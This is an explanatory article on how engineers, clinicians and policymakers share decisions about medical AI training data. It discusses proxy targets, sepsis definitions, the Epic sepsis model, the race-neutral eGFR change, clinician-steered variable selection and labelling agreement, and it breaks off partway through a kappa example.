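# How engineers, clinicians and policymakers share decisions about the data behind medical AI

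## The decisions behind a medical training dataset, and who takes them

A medical AI model is software that uses patterns in earlier patients' data to estimate something about a patient, such as the chance of a disease or sudden decline. The earlier patients' data, called training data, include test results, images, notes and usually a label for each patient, which is the answer the model learns to reproduce ("sepsis" or "no sepsis"). People decide which outcome to label, whose records to include, which entries to discard and who may see the rest. Data governance is the set of rules and procedures for making these decisions and assigning responsibility for them.

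Three groups take most of the decisions. Engineers, including data scientists, build the dataset and the model. Clinicians treat the patients and write most of the record. Nurses count as clinicians in their own right because they watch patients for longer than doctors do and record different things. Policymakers, including legislators, regulators and the officials who set a hospital's data policy, write the rules.

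In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) suggest that structured collaboration among engineers, policymakers and experts in the field, through "shared decision-making frameworks", can improve the quality of training data and the relevance of models. This is a plausible hypothesis, but their experiment did not test it. The 74 healthcare experts who edited the training data of a diabetes model worked individually, without engineers or policymakers, and the experiment did not compare shared decision-making with any other approach. The suggestion is one of several design implications they list after the experiment, which they call preliminary and ask others to test.

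In the claim about training data, "shared decision-making" means that professional groups share the decisions. In medicine, the term normally means that a doctor and a patient choose a treatment together, which *Critical conversations*, an article on chatbots in pediatric intensive care, describes as part of a shift away from medical paternalism.

### One dataset, seven decisions

A hospital with five years of electronic records might want a model that warns ward staff when an inpatient is likely to deteriorate within a day. Building and maintaining that model requires at least seven decisions: what to predict, which patients and variables to include, how to label the data, what to correct, what to disclose, who gets access and when to retrain.

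Patient records contain no exact measure of "deterioration", so the team needs a substitute. Engineers can count unplanned transfers to intensive care, cardiac arrests or deaths, and they know which of these happen often enough for a model to learn. Clinicians know what each count leaves out. Whether a patient is transferred depends partly on whether intensive care has a free bed, and a patient whose decline a nurse catches early may never be counted.

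In practice, engineers often choose the outcome a model will predict. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how, based on interviews with 15 data scientists, seven of them in healthcare. Several had hard cutoffs for predictive performance, but the group tended to be flexible about validity, meaning whether the chosen outcome measures what it stands for. One interviewee, who was predicting complications of diabetes, found a cardiovascular outcome too hard to predict and replaced it with a kidney outcome, even though the model's inputs included kidney markers closely related to that outcome's definition. The project was a demonstration of a method, and the interviewee would have worried more about a model for the clinic. Policymakers decide which uses of a finished model to permit or pay for, but they see the final outcome presented as the model's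 purpose and can easily miss the alternatives the team dropped.

Choosing which patients to include is partly a clinical decision. An engineer may sensibly prefer admissions with complete data, but Banerji, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clinicians must participate in the development of multimodal AI* that clinicians order more tests for some patients than for others, so a database of people with many linked tests over-represents serious disease. One of the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed ran into a version of this problem with a model to flag coeliac disease in a general clinic. The model predicted test results well, and its accuracy on the available data did not reveal the flaw. The data scientist then realised that the patients with test results had already looked ill to a physician, whereas the clinic would run the model on everyone. The team could find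 no workaround and dropped the project.

Variables raise the same kind of problem. Banerji and colleagues note that radiology staff more often take chest X-rays from front to back when a patient is frail, so the type of image carries information about the patient. Nurses' entries carry information too. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* describes CONCERN, a model that looks for signs of nurses' worry in the record. Nurses write their concerns in comment fields that colleagues rarely view, although a nurse's concern is a valid reason to intervene before any vital sign changes. The warning system that grew out of this work uses the frequency and timing of nurses' assessments to produce hourly risk scores, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. An engineer who had never worked a night shift might mistake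 an extra set of readings at 3 a.m. for noise.

Policymakers limit the decisions of both engineers and clinicians by setting rules on which records a team may link or keep. They know the dangers of holding too much data, but they may not see which patients a rule excludes from the dataset. Those exclusions can cause representation bias, the error that arises when some groups are too rare in the training data.

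Clinicians cannot always state the rule they follow when they label data, even though labelling seems the most clinical of the decisions. Guerdan and colleagues describe a data scientist who worked with a vet to define animal diseases in a set of records. They read clinical notes to find animals the current definition had misclassified, then changed the definition, and repeated this 20 to 30 times. The data scientist was content to leave about 10% of cases mislabelled. Clinicians also disagree with one another, notoriously over the middle grades of tumours. Engineers control how much of that disagreement the dataset records, because they choose whether it stores one label per patient or several. The bodies that write clinical guidelines also influence labels, though they probably do not think of their work that way. Banerji and colleagues cite an estimate that half of clinical guidelines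 are out of date within 5.8 years. When a guideline changes the definition of a disease, labels from the first year of a hospital's dataset may no longer be correct by the fifth.

The next step is cleaning the data. Engineers are good at finding gaps, duplicates and impossible values, but whether an odd value is an error is often a clinical question. Banerji and colleagues give the example of pathology software, which commonly discards the white areas of a tissue slide because they contain no tumour. In a biopsy of a fatty liver, those areas are fat cells, and they matter. In the deterioration dataset, a missing blood test may mean that a doctor saw no reason to order one, and filling the gap with an average would erase that judgment. Clinicians can misjudge how an edit will affect the model, and some of the participants in the diabetes experiment made their model worse. Policymakers have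 no reason to edit individual values. They can require a log of changes, but they cannot tell from it whether a change made clinical sense.

Someone has to decide how much of the dataset's history to disclose. Engineers know which filters they ran, and clinicians know, for example, that one ward changed its monitors in year three, but they might not think these details are worth recording. Policymakers can require disclosure, but they have to guess which facts later users will need.

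Access is the decision that hospitals and the law control most directly. Engineers know how to extract and protect the data, but may underestimate how recognisable a patient with a rare illness remains after their name is removed. Clinicians often broker access without being sure of the rules. Ye, Ma and Abuhashish (2025), in *The Collaborations among Healthcare Systems, Research Institutions, and Industry*, analysed a survey of 5,142 Chinese radiology clinicians, published in a March 2019 white paper. About three-quarters thought anonymisation and confidentiality agreements were necessary, and 23% were unclear about the relevant policies. Policymakers have more difficulty seeing what is lost when access is refused, because no one can observe the benefits of a model that could not be trained.

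Patients' stake is most obvious in the access decision, since the data are about them, yet they have the least say of anyone. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that patients have received less attention than clinicians or regulators, and that no settled standard exists for what to tell them about an AI system's role and limitations. A patient might object to a use of the record that all the professionals consider harmless, or point out that an entry is wrong. A hospital can put patients on the body that decides, but agreement among the three professional groups does not amount to patients' consent.

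The last decision recurs for as long as the hospital uses the model. Treatments, patients and recording habits change, and a model trained on old data slowly loses accuracy, a process known as dataset drift. Banerji and colleagues show that engineers need clinicians' help to detect it. To work out how much new data a check requires, engineers must assume how large a change to look for and how often missing one is acceptable, and clinicians are better placed to supply both numbers. The remedy also depends on the cause. After a guideline changes, the team may be able to relabel old records, whereas a new treatment requires new data on the patients who receive it. Regulators can require monitoring, but they have tended to assess a product more than the setting in which people use it. *From Bench to Bedside* traces calls for a broader assessment back to 2020, and adds that the US Food and Drug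 Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine.

### When engineers do the data work alone

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known account of what goes wrong with the data, though it predates the current generation of models. Between May and July 2020, the researchers interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa for about 75 minutes each. All worked in fields where errors can hurt people, and 19 worked in health. The researchers studied what they called "data cascades", problems in the data that compound unnoticed and cause damage later, often after deployment. Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more in a given project.

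The researchers traced the cascades to four causes. The most common (54.7%) was that real-world conditions were messier than the training data. For example, models for eye disease that had been trained on clean images failed because of specks of dust. The second was too little knowledge of the field (43.4%, or 23 people), followed by conflicting incentives (32.1%) and poor documentation (20.8%).

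The second cause bears most directly on shared decisions. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021) explains that developers had discarded records, corrected values and merged datasets in fields they did not know, relying on technical skill where they needed someone from the field. Many teams did work with experts, but mostly to collect data or to help once a model had failed. In the clearest case, which is not a medical one, a team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike, and the patrollers who received its predictions said the locations were wrong. Most of the poaching attacks had never been recorded in the data.

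Clinicians may have little incentive to collect good data, even when asked. One health developer in India found that 25–30% of doctors' recordings for a project ran under ten minutes and were useless for analysis. The doctors did not want to run the test for that long, and the team had to explain why length mattered.

The 92% is the share of interviewees who described a cascade when asked about data problems, not a failure rate for AI projects. The researchers interviewed developers and founders but not nurses or doctors, and they did not compare teams that involved experts early with teams that did not. The interviews are good evidence that separating developers from experts does harm, but they do not show whether a formal procedure for joint decisions would have prevented it, or whether one knowledgeable colleague nearby would have helped as much.

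### Being asked and having a say

Many projects can say they "involved clinicians", but that can mean anything from informing them to letting them decide. Suppose the engineers on the deterioration model want to leave out patients receiving end-of-life care. If they send the senior ward nurse a note about it, she is informed. If they ask for her opinion but remain free to ignore it, she is consulted. If she drafts the exclusion rule with them, she is collaborating. She is deciding only if the rule cannot take effect without her agreement. She then has a decision right, which is the authority to approve, change or refuse something.

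Delgado and colleagues divide the range of participation slightly differently in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), which aims to help people judge how much real agency a participatory project gives to those it affects. *Critical conversations* lists their modes of participation as consult, include, collaborate and own. Delgado and colleagues found that current practice leans towards the consultative end.

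The limited evidence from medicine points the same way. Banerji and colleagues want clinicians to be "codevelopers" and not only advisers, and cite a systematic review of AI tools whose makers had sought clinicians' input. Even in that favourable sample, just 22% of studies involved clinicians throughout development, against 82% at deployment, and most of the involvement consisted of interviews, questionnaires and surveys. In the Chinese survey, clinicians mainly contributed images (89%), clinical information (76%) and help with labelling (70%). These are contributions of material and labour, which carry no right to make decisions. In addition, 79% of hospitals had no engineering staff working on AI research with whom clinicians could share decisions. The survey is years old and covers one specialty in one country, so its figures may understate how much decisions are shared now.

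Nurses are less involved in these decisions than even doctors are. Miao, Zhang and Bao (2026), in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Nursing for Noncommunicable Chronic Diseases*, reviewed 43 studies and list scarce nursing data and limited attention to nurses' roles among the obstacles to such tools. A project can involve nurses more, and to different degrees at once. *Promoting User Involvement to Foster Technological Citizenship in the Digitizing Healthcare Domain* describes a patient-monitoring camera whose developers had a research nurse in the core team and consulted ward nurses through interviews and focus groups. The ward nurses saw that the camera could detect deterioration early, but warned that fewer bedside visits could weaken their own clinical reasoning, which matters to anyone planning to train a model on nurses' observations.

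*"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) describes a system for extracting facts from cancer patients' charts. Nine clinical researchers from seven teams defined their own extraction tasks, while engineers pulled the datasets and hosted the platform securely.

### The parts of a framework

That kind of collaboration can depend on goodwill. A shared decision-making framework is a fixed arrangement that still works when goodwill is gone, and it needs five parts: members, decision rights, a procedure, a rule for settling disagreement and a record.

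For the end-of-life exclusion, the members might be an engineer, a ward nurse, a doctor, the hospital's data protection officer and perhaps a patient. Their decision rights can differ. The nurse and the doctor might have to approve any change to who is in the dataset, while the officer can block a use of the data but has no vote on clinical definitions. The procedure might require a written proposal, a count of the patients affected and a week for comment. If the doctor and the engineer still disagree, the rule might be that the team asks a second doctor, or trains the model both ways and compares the results. The members need to agree on that rule beforehand, because once a dispute arises, each of them knows which rule would suit them.

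Bhattacharya and colleagues make two other suggestions that would form part of such a framework, though they do not describe one in these terms. One is a procedure in which experts approve one another's changes to training data and seek group consensus. The other is version control, as programmers use for code, so that experts can track, reverse and audit each edit.

The record matters most when something goes wrong. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, participants were unsure who would be responsible for harm after an AI-influenced decision: the clinician who accepted the advice, the hospital that approved the tool, the developer, or the regulator that licensed it. They were discussing bedside care, but responsibility is also unclear when five people have shaped a dataset, and sharing decisions more widely could make it less clear.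 If the model later misses dying patients, the hospital will need to know who proposed the exclusion, who approved it, and what information they had at the time.

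## Choosing what the model predicts and from which variables

Like the team predicting deterioration, a hospital that wants to help the patients who need the most care, or to catch sepsis early, has records of only substitutes for what it wants to know. The substitute it picks becomes the model's target. Data scientists call this step from aim to target "problem formulation."

The usual accuracy figures compare a model's output with the target, so they cannot show whether the target matches the model's intended purpose. Choosing variables raises a similar problem, because a variable can predict the target very well for reasons that make the prediction useless.

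### Cost in place of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-documented case of a bad target, in a commercial product that US health systems used to pick patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex needs extra help, including dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

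The programmes were meant for the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict because it depends on what would happen to the same patient with and without the extra care. Health systems therefore assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Developers measured need by each patient's total medical spending in the following year, which insurance claims record for everyone. This was a reasonable choice, since sicker people cost more on average and the programmes existed partly to save money. It was also standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them on how well they predicted cost.

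Outsiders rarely get to see inside a commercial algorithm, but Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its target, its scores and the patients' later health. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Race was not among the algorithm's inputs. The researchers asked whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups. If R is the score and Y is some later outcome, an unbiased score satisfies

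E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

that is, Black and White patients with the same score go on to have the same average outcome.

The algorithm roughly passed when Y was cost but failed badly when Y was health. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

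Both results arise because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Drawing on earlier research, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach even for insured people, and that distrust and doctors' biases play a part. Whatever the causes, an accurate prediction of cost had to understate Black patients' illness. The researchers simulated a fair version of the algorithm by replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

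They then trained three new models, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

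An engineer who looked only at the first two columns could defend any of these models. The models differ much more in the last column, but nobody would find that difference without asking who was in the group.

Doctors had a say only after the algorithm had run. The hospital asked them to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given a statistically indistinguishable 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%. This is probably the study's most useful finding for anyone deciding when to involve clinicians, because the doctors' judgment barely made up for a target that others had already chosen.

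The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. These are recalculations on existing data, so they don't measure how many more patients got a nurse. But they show that the manufacturer could remove most of the bias without any new statistical technique, once people who understood the clinical purpose had questioned the target.

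*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls this problem label bias and has reviewers check whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. It also describes a similar problem with the input variables in a model of stroke risk. The significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury, none of which is relevant to predicting stroke. These variables identify people who use a lot of healthcare, so the model may work differently for people who use little.

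### Three definitions of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. No single test establishes it, so labelling thousands of old records for sepsis requires a rule that a computer can apply. US hospitals commonly use three such rules. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that each has its own purpose. Researchers and model developers mostly use Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the main federal health insurance programmes, uses SEP-1 to report on hospital quality. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed the Adult Sepsis Event to count cases for public health.

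The rules use different evidence from the record. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. To apply it by computer, researchers treat an infection as suspected when a clinician has ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and given antibiotics at around the same time. The Adult Sepsis Event is stricter about infection because it requires a sustained course of antibiotics. SEP-1 uses older criteria for inflammation, along with signs of organ failure.

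Dutta and colleagues tested how much the choice of sepsis definition matters. They ran one sepsis model on 198,494 patient visits at the Mass General Brigham hospitals between March and August 2024 and evaluated the same scores against each definition. Clinicians did not see the scores. The model came from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic record software, and the hospitals had trained it on their own earlier patients using the Sepsis-3 definition.

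The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The last two columns of the table assume an alert threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median warning |
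|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The Sepsis-3 definition yields more than twice as many cases as SEP-1. The model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it best under SEP-1, but its flags are more often correct under Sepsis-3, partly because there are more cases. A hospital's quality officer and its research lead could therefore disagree about whether to buy the model, even if each cited a correct figure from this table.

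Engineers cannot tell from the data alone which definition to use. A hospital that wants to start treatment sooner needs a definition that matches when its clinicians would act, while a hospital worried about its quality scores has reason to prefer the regulator's definition. Doctors also disagree about individual patients, but the choice of definition changes thousands of labels at once.

A definition also sets the time at which sepsis began, and clinicians may not accept that either. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. A model that predicts Sepsis-3 onset three hours ahead would therefore alert them four hours after that time. The survey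 used only eight cases, and clinicians may act sooner on paper than on a busy ward. Still, a team could run a similar survey at very little cost before training a model.

### Treatment orders as inputs

A doctor who suspects sepsis will order blood cultures, a lactate test and often antibiotics. If those orders are among a model's variables, the model can predict sepsis from the doctor's existing suspicion. It will then look accurate on old records but won't alert staff to cases they don't already suspect.

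Researchers suspected this of the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The model used a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables to give a risk score. Its variables included antibiotics. A 2021 evaluation, which Dutta and colleagues summarise, found an AUC of 0.63 under a definition of sepsis based on SEP-1. At the alert threshold the evaluators tested, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

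Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined the timing of predictions in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of the hospital stays they studied, or 4.9%. The AUC was 0.62 when they counted every prediction made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they left out predictions made after clinicians had already recognised the illness. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in a University of Michigan statement (2024) that some of the model's data probably encoded clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, "perhaps unintentionally".

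Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and reported benefits for patients. That may be true, but it does not address the point about timing. Outside estimates of the AUC range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The highest comes from a study that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, and the lowest is Kamran and colleagues' result for predictions made before sepsis was recognised. The first version of the model used the same fixed weights everywhere, so the spread must come from differences in the hospitals, the definitions of sepsis and the predictions each study counted.

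Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Hospitals can train it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version and more than 100 organisations were still using the first, according to Epic figures reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

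Wong and colleagues compared the versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran unseen, so both scored the same patients. Under Sepsis-3, the new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system, and the old version's was 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. The new version is a real improvement, and its performance before those orders suggests that it does more than reflect what doctors already suspect.

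False alarms remain common. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that used another's threshold could get very different results. The study also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan.

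The new version may still rely on doctors' orders, because its inputs include medication and procedures. Dutta and colleagues found that the Sepsis-3 AUC did not fall when they kept only predictions made before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only those made before the first lactate order. They conclude that performance did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result.

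Changing the inputs also leaves a deeper problem with the labels unsolved. Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues apply it, counts only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. If everyone on the ward missed a patient's sepsis, the patient is labelled as not having it, and a model that raised the alarm would be scored as wrong. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which help create the label that makes the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but point out that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which makes the second less worrying. Reviewing charts by hand would catch some of the missed patients, but it is far too slow for 227,091 visits.

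Local testing has also disappointed for predictions other than sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports that the five Epic prediction tools it covers, including ones for readmission and missed appointments, performed less well and less consistently in outside studies than in Epic's own figures.

### Removing race from the kidney equation

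In the US, kidney specialists, laboratories and transplant officials recently removed race from a clinical formula that had used it for decades. The formula, which is not machine learning, calculates the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, usually from a blood test and a few facts about the patient. Older versions raised the estimate for Black patients, so their kidneys appeared healthier than those of other patients with the same blood test result.

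This mattered most for transplants, because a patient can start to build up waiting time once eGFR falls to 20, and patients who have waited longer get higher priority. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that patients reached the threshold sooner if the calculation left out race. They also found that the common formulas matched directly measured kidney function poorly, so the estimates were imprecise for individual patients whether or not they included race.

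Clinicians made the first formal move in 2020, when the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force that recommended a race-neutral equation, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* recounts. Laboratories calculate the figure that doctors see, so they had to put the new equation into practice, and the task force could only make recommendations to them. According to BlackDoctor's *Correcting Race-Based Kidney Equations Led to More Kidney Transplants for Black Candidates*, the task force urged every US laboratory to switch immediately and to use cystatin C, another substance in the blood that reflects kidney function.

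The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, could compel transplant programmes to act. Its board banned race-based calculations in June 2022, and OPTN says the ban took effect on 27 July. But the ban didn't help Black patients who had joined the waiting list late because of the old formula. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* proposed giving programmes a year to review their lists, with participation "encouraged, but not mandatory". The board unanimously approved a policy with compulsory participation on 5 December 2022, and it came into force a month later, according to OPTN.

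To correct a patient's waiting time, a transplant programme had to document that the patient's eGFR was above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or below without it, according to slides from the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR). OPTN then backdated the waiting time to the date of that result. Programmes had until 3 January 2024 to notify everyone on their lists and submit the corrections.

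More than 21,000 Black candidates gained a median of 1.7 years, a lot when the average wait is three to five years, according to a *JAMA Internal Medicine* study reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The researchers followed 181,314 transplant candidates from January 2022 to June 2025 and compared trends before and after the policy. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change, then levelled off. The study had no randomised comparison group, so other changes at the same time could explain part of the rise.

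OPTN (2024) found that, two years after the ban, Black patients' chance of a transplant within a year of joining the list had risen by 3.2 percentage points. Deaths on the waiting list fell for every group, so the new equation is unlikely to be the main reason for that decline.

Some patients did not get back the waiting time they had lost. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* examined 274 Black patients who were eligible for a correction at one transplant centre. Of these, 109 received one, while 104 lacked the laboratory results needed to prove their case. Others had already had a transplant, left the list or died. Removing the variable did not undo its effects for patients whose old blood tests had not been kept.

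A model trained on eGFR values from before the formula changed may carry over the old race adjustment, even if the team leaves race out of its own variables. Leaving race out also doesn't guarantee fairness, since the cost algorithm was unfair without using it. Teams have to work out how each variable affects the people the model will rank. For a stored eGFR value, that means asking the laboratory which equation it used and when it switched.

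### A clinical team steers an AI agent

Free-text notes make choosing variables much harder because they contain far more possible variables than a team could list. *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called HACHI, in which an AI agent (a language model that can also run statistical tools) searches for variables. A team of clinicians and data scientists reviews what it finds and tells it what to change.

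The agent extracts key phrases from each patient's notes and finds the ones most closely associated with the outcome. It uses these and its general medical knowledge to propose yes/no questions such as "Does the note mention the patient having a headache?" It then answers each question for every patient, fits a simple weighted model and keeps a new question only if it improves predictions on data reserved for checking. The finished model is a short list of questions that a clinician can answer at the bedside without any AI.

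Between rounds, the team uses a private web page to see the questions, the agent's answer for each patient and the cases the model got wrong. The team can then rewrite the agent's instructions, remove patients or change how much weight each group of patients gets. Reviewing and giving feedback took the team one to two hours per round.

The first task was to predict which children with a head injury had a traumatic brain injury, so that fewer would need a CT scan, which exposes them to radiation. The team had one emergency doctor, one clinical data analyst and three data scientists. It began with 400 cases and 400 controls from two hospital campuses in California and asked for a model with five questions.

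The first model's AUC of 0.92 surprised the team. When they read the questions it used, they found that one was about a brain bleed, which doctors typically discover from the scan that the model was supposed to help them decide on. About half of these children had arrived from another hospital already diagnosed or scanned, and the notes of others mentioned scan results despite a filter on dates. Another question was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard score of consciousness, so it measured what the doctor chose to write down rather than the child's condition. The team removed the affected patients, leaving 304 cases, and the same model's AUC fell to 0.88. The sepsis case involved the same problem, but here the team caught it before anyone used the model.

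In the second round, a normal coma score appeared to raise the risk of brain injury, which made no clinical sense. The data scientists added a rule that each variable had to push the risk in the expected direction, with the language model rather than the doctor deciding which direction to expect. After the third round, the team compared the two campuses and found an AUC of 0.93 at Oakland but only 0.71 at Mission Bay, which had supplied a quarter of the patients. Loss of consciousness was a strong sign at Oakland, a trauma centre that sees more severe cases, and a weak one at Mission Bay. When the team gave both campuses equal weight, Mission Bay's AUC rose to 0.86 and Oakland's stayed the same, for an overall AUC of 0.91.

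The final questions covered loss of consciousness, altered mental state, headache, head trauma and normal walking. For comparison, the researchers used the same notes to reconstruct PECARN, the most widely used rule for these decisions. Their reconstruction scored 0.75. OpenEvidence, an AI tool for searching medical literature, produced a list of risk factors in a single attempt, and a model built from that list scored 0.85. With thresholds set to detect a little over 90% of brain injuries, HACHI correctly ruled out brain injury in 81% of the children without one, compared with 56% for PECARN and 64% for the model built from the OpenEvidence list.

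These comparisons probably make HACHI look better than it is. PECARN was designed to miss almost no injuries, and doctors apply it to a child in front of them rather than to notes. The HACHI team also seems to have measured its progress on patients whose results it had examined between rounds, and a rise from 0.88 to 0.91 is small given only a few hundred cases.

The second task had a cleaner test. An anaesthetist, a clinical data analyst and two data scientists wanted to predict which adults would develop acute kidney injury within seven days of general surgery. They used preoperative notes from 800 patients who developed it and 800 who did not, and kept a later group, from April to December 2024, for a separate test.

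| Model | AUC, main period | AUC, later patients |
|---|---|---|
| HACHI, round 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| HACHI, round 2 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| HACHI, round 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| OpenEvidence list | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Kheterpal model (existing risk score) | 0.64–0.66 | 0.67 |

The big improvement came after the first round, when the team noticed that the instructions had limited the agent to considering the patient, even though the type of surgery often matters more. The anaesthetist also suggested other factors to look for. In the third round the team asked for precise definitions, because two clinicians could answer a vague question differently for the same patient. "High-risk surgery", for instance, was given examples, including an expected blood loss of more than 500 millilitres. The definitions did not improve the result on later patients, but they made the model easier to use consistently. The anaesthetist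 had suspected that patients' regular medicines would help, but none of the ten final questions was mainly about medicines.

Even the final model is a weak screening tool. In the main period, with the threshold set to catch 92% of kidney injuries, it correctly ruled out injury in only 31% of the patients who stayed well. With the OpenEvidence list, the figure was 27% at almost the same setting.

In *More Than "Means to an End"* (2026), HACHI's developers say that clinicians' feedback went well beyond what they had expected, and they credit the web page for making it practical. The errors the teams caught are convincing evidence that someone with clinical knowledge should check the variables before a model goes any further. It is less clear how much the clinicians added to the AUC, because the researchers did not run the agent for the same number of rounds without them and used software to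 stand in for a clinician who lists risk factors once. Each team also had only one practising doctor. Feng and colleagues accept that the results depend on the team's expertise, and they have not yet tested whether a different team, given the same notes, would notice the brain bleeds.

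## Turning clinicians' disagreement into training labels

Even after a team has chosen a target, clinicians may label the same record differently. Most models train on one label per patient, so someone has to combine the clinicians' labels into one. An engineer can do this with a line of code that no clinician ever sees, and that code then sets the label for every case on which the clinicians disagreed.

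### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious measure of agreement is the share of cases to which two clinicians give the same label. It misleads when one label is much more common than the other, because two people who nearly always say "no" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance if each had assigned the same total of "yes" labels and the same total of "no" labels as before, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

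*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which two veterinary eye specialists separately examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding.

| | Second examiner: fit | Second examiner: unfit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First examiner: fit | 52 | 6 | 58 |
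| First examiner: unfit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 7 | 60 |

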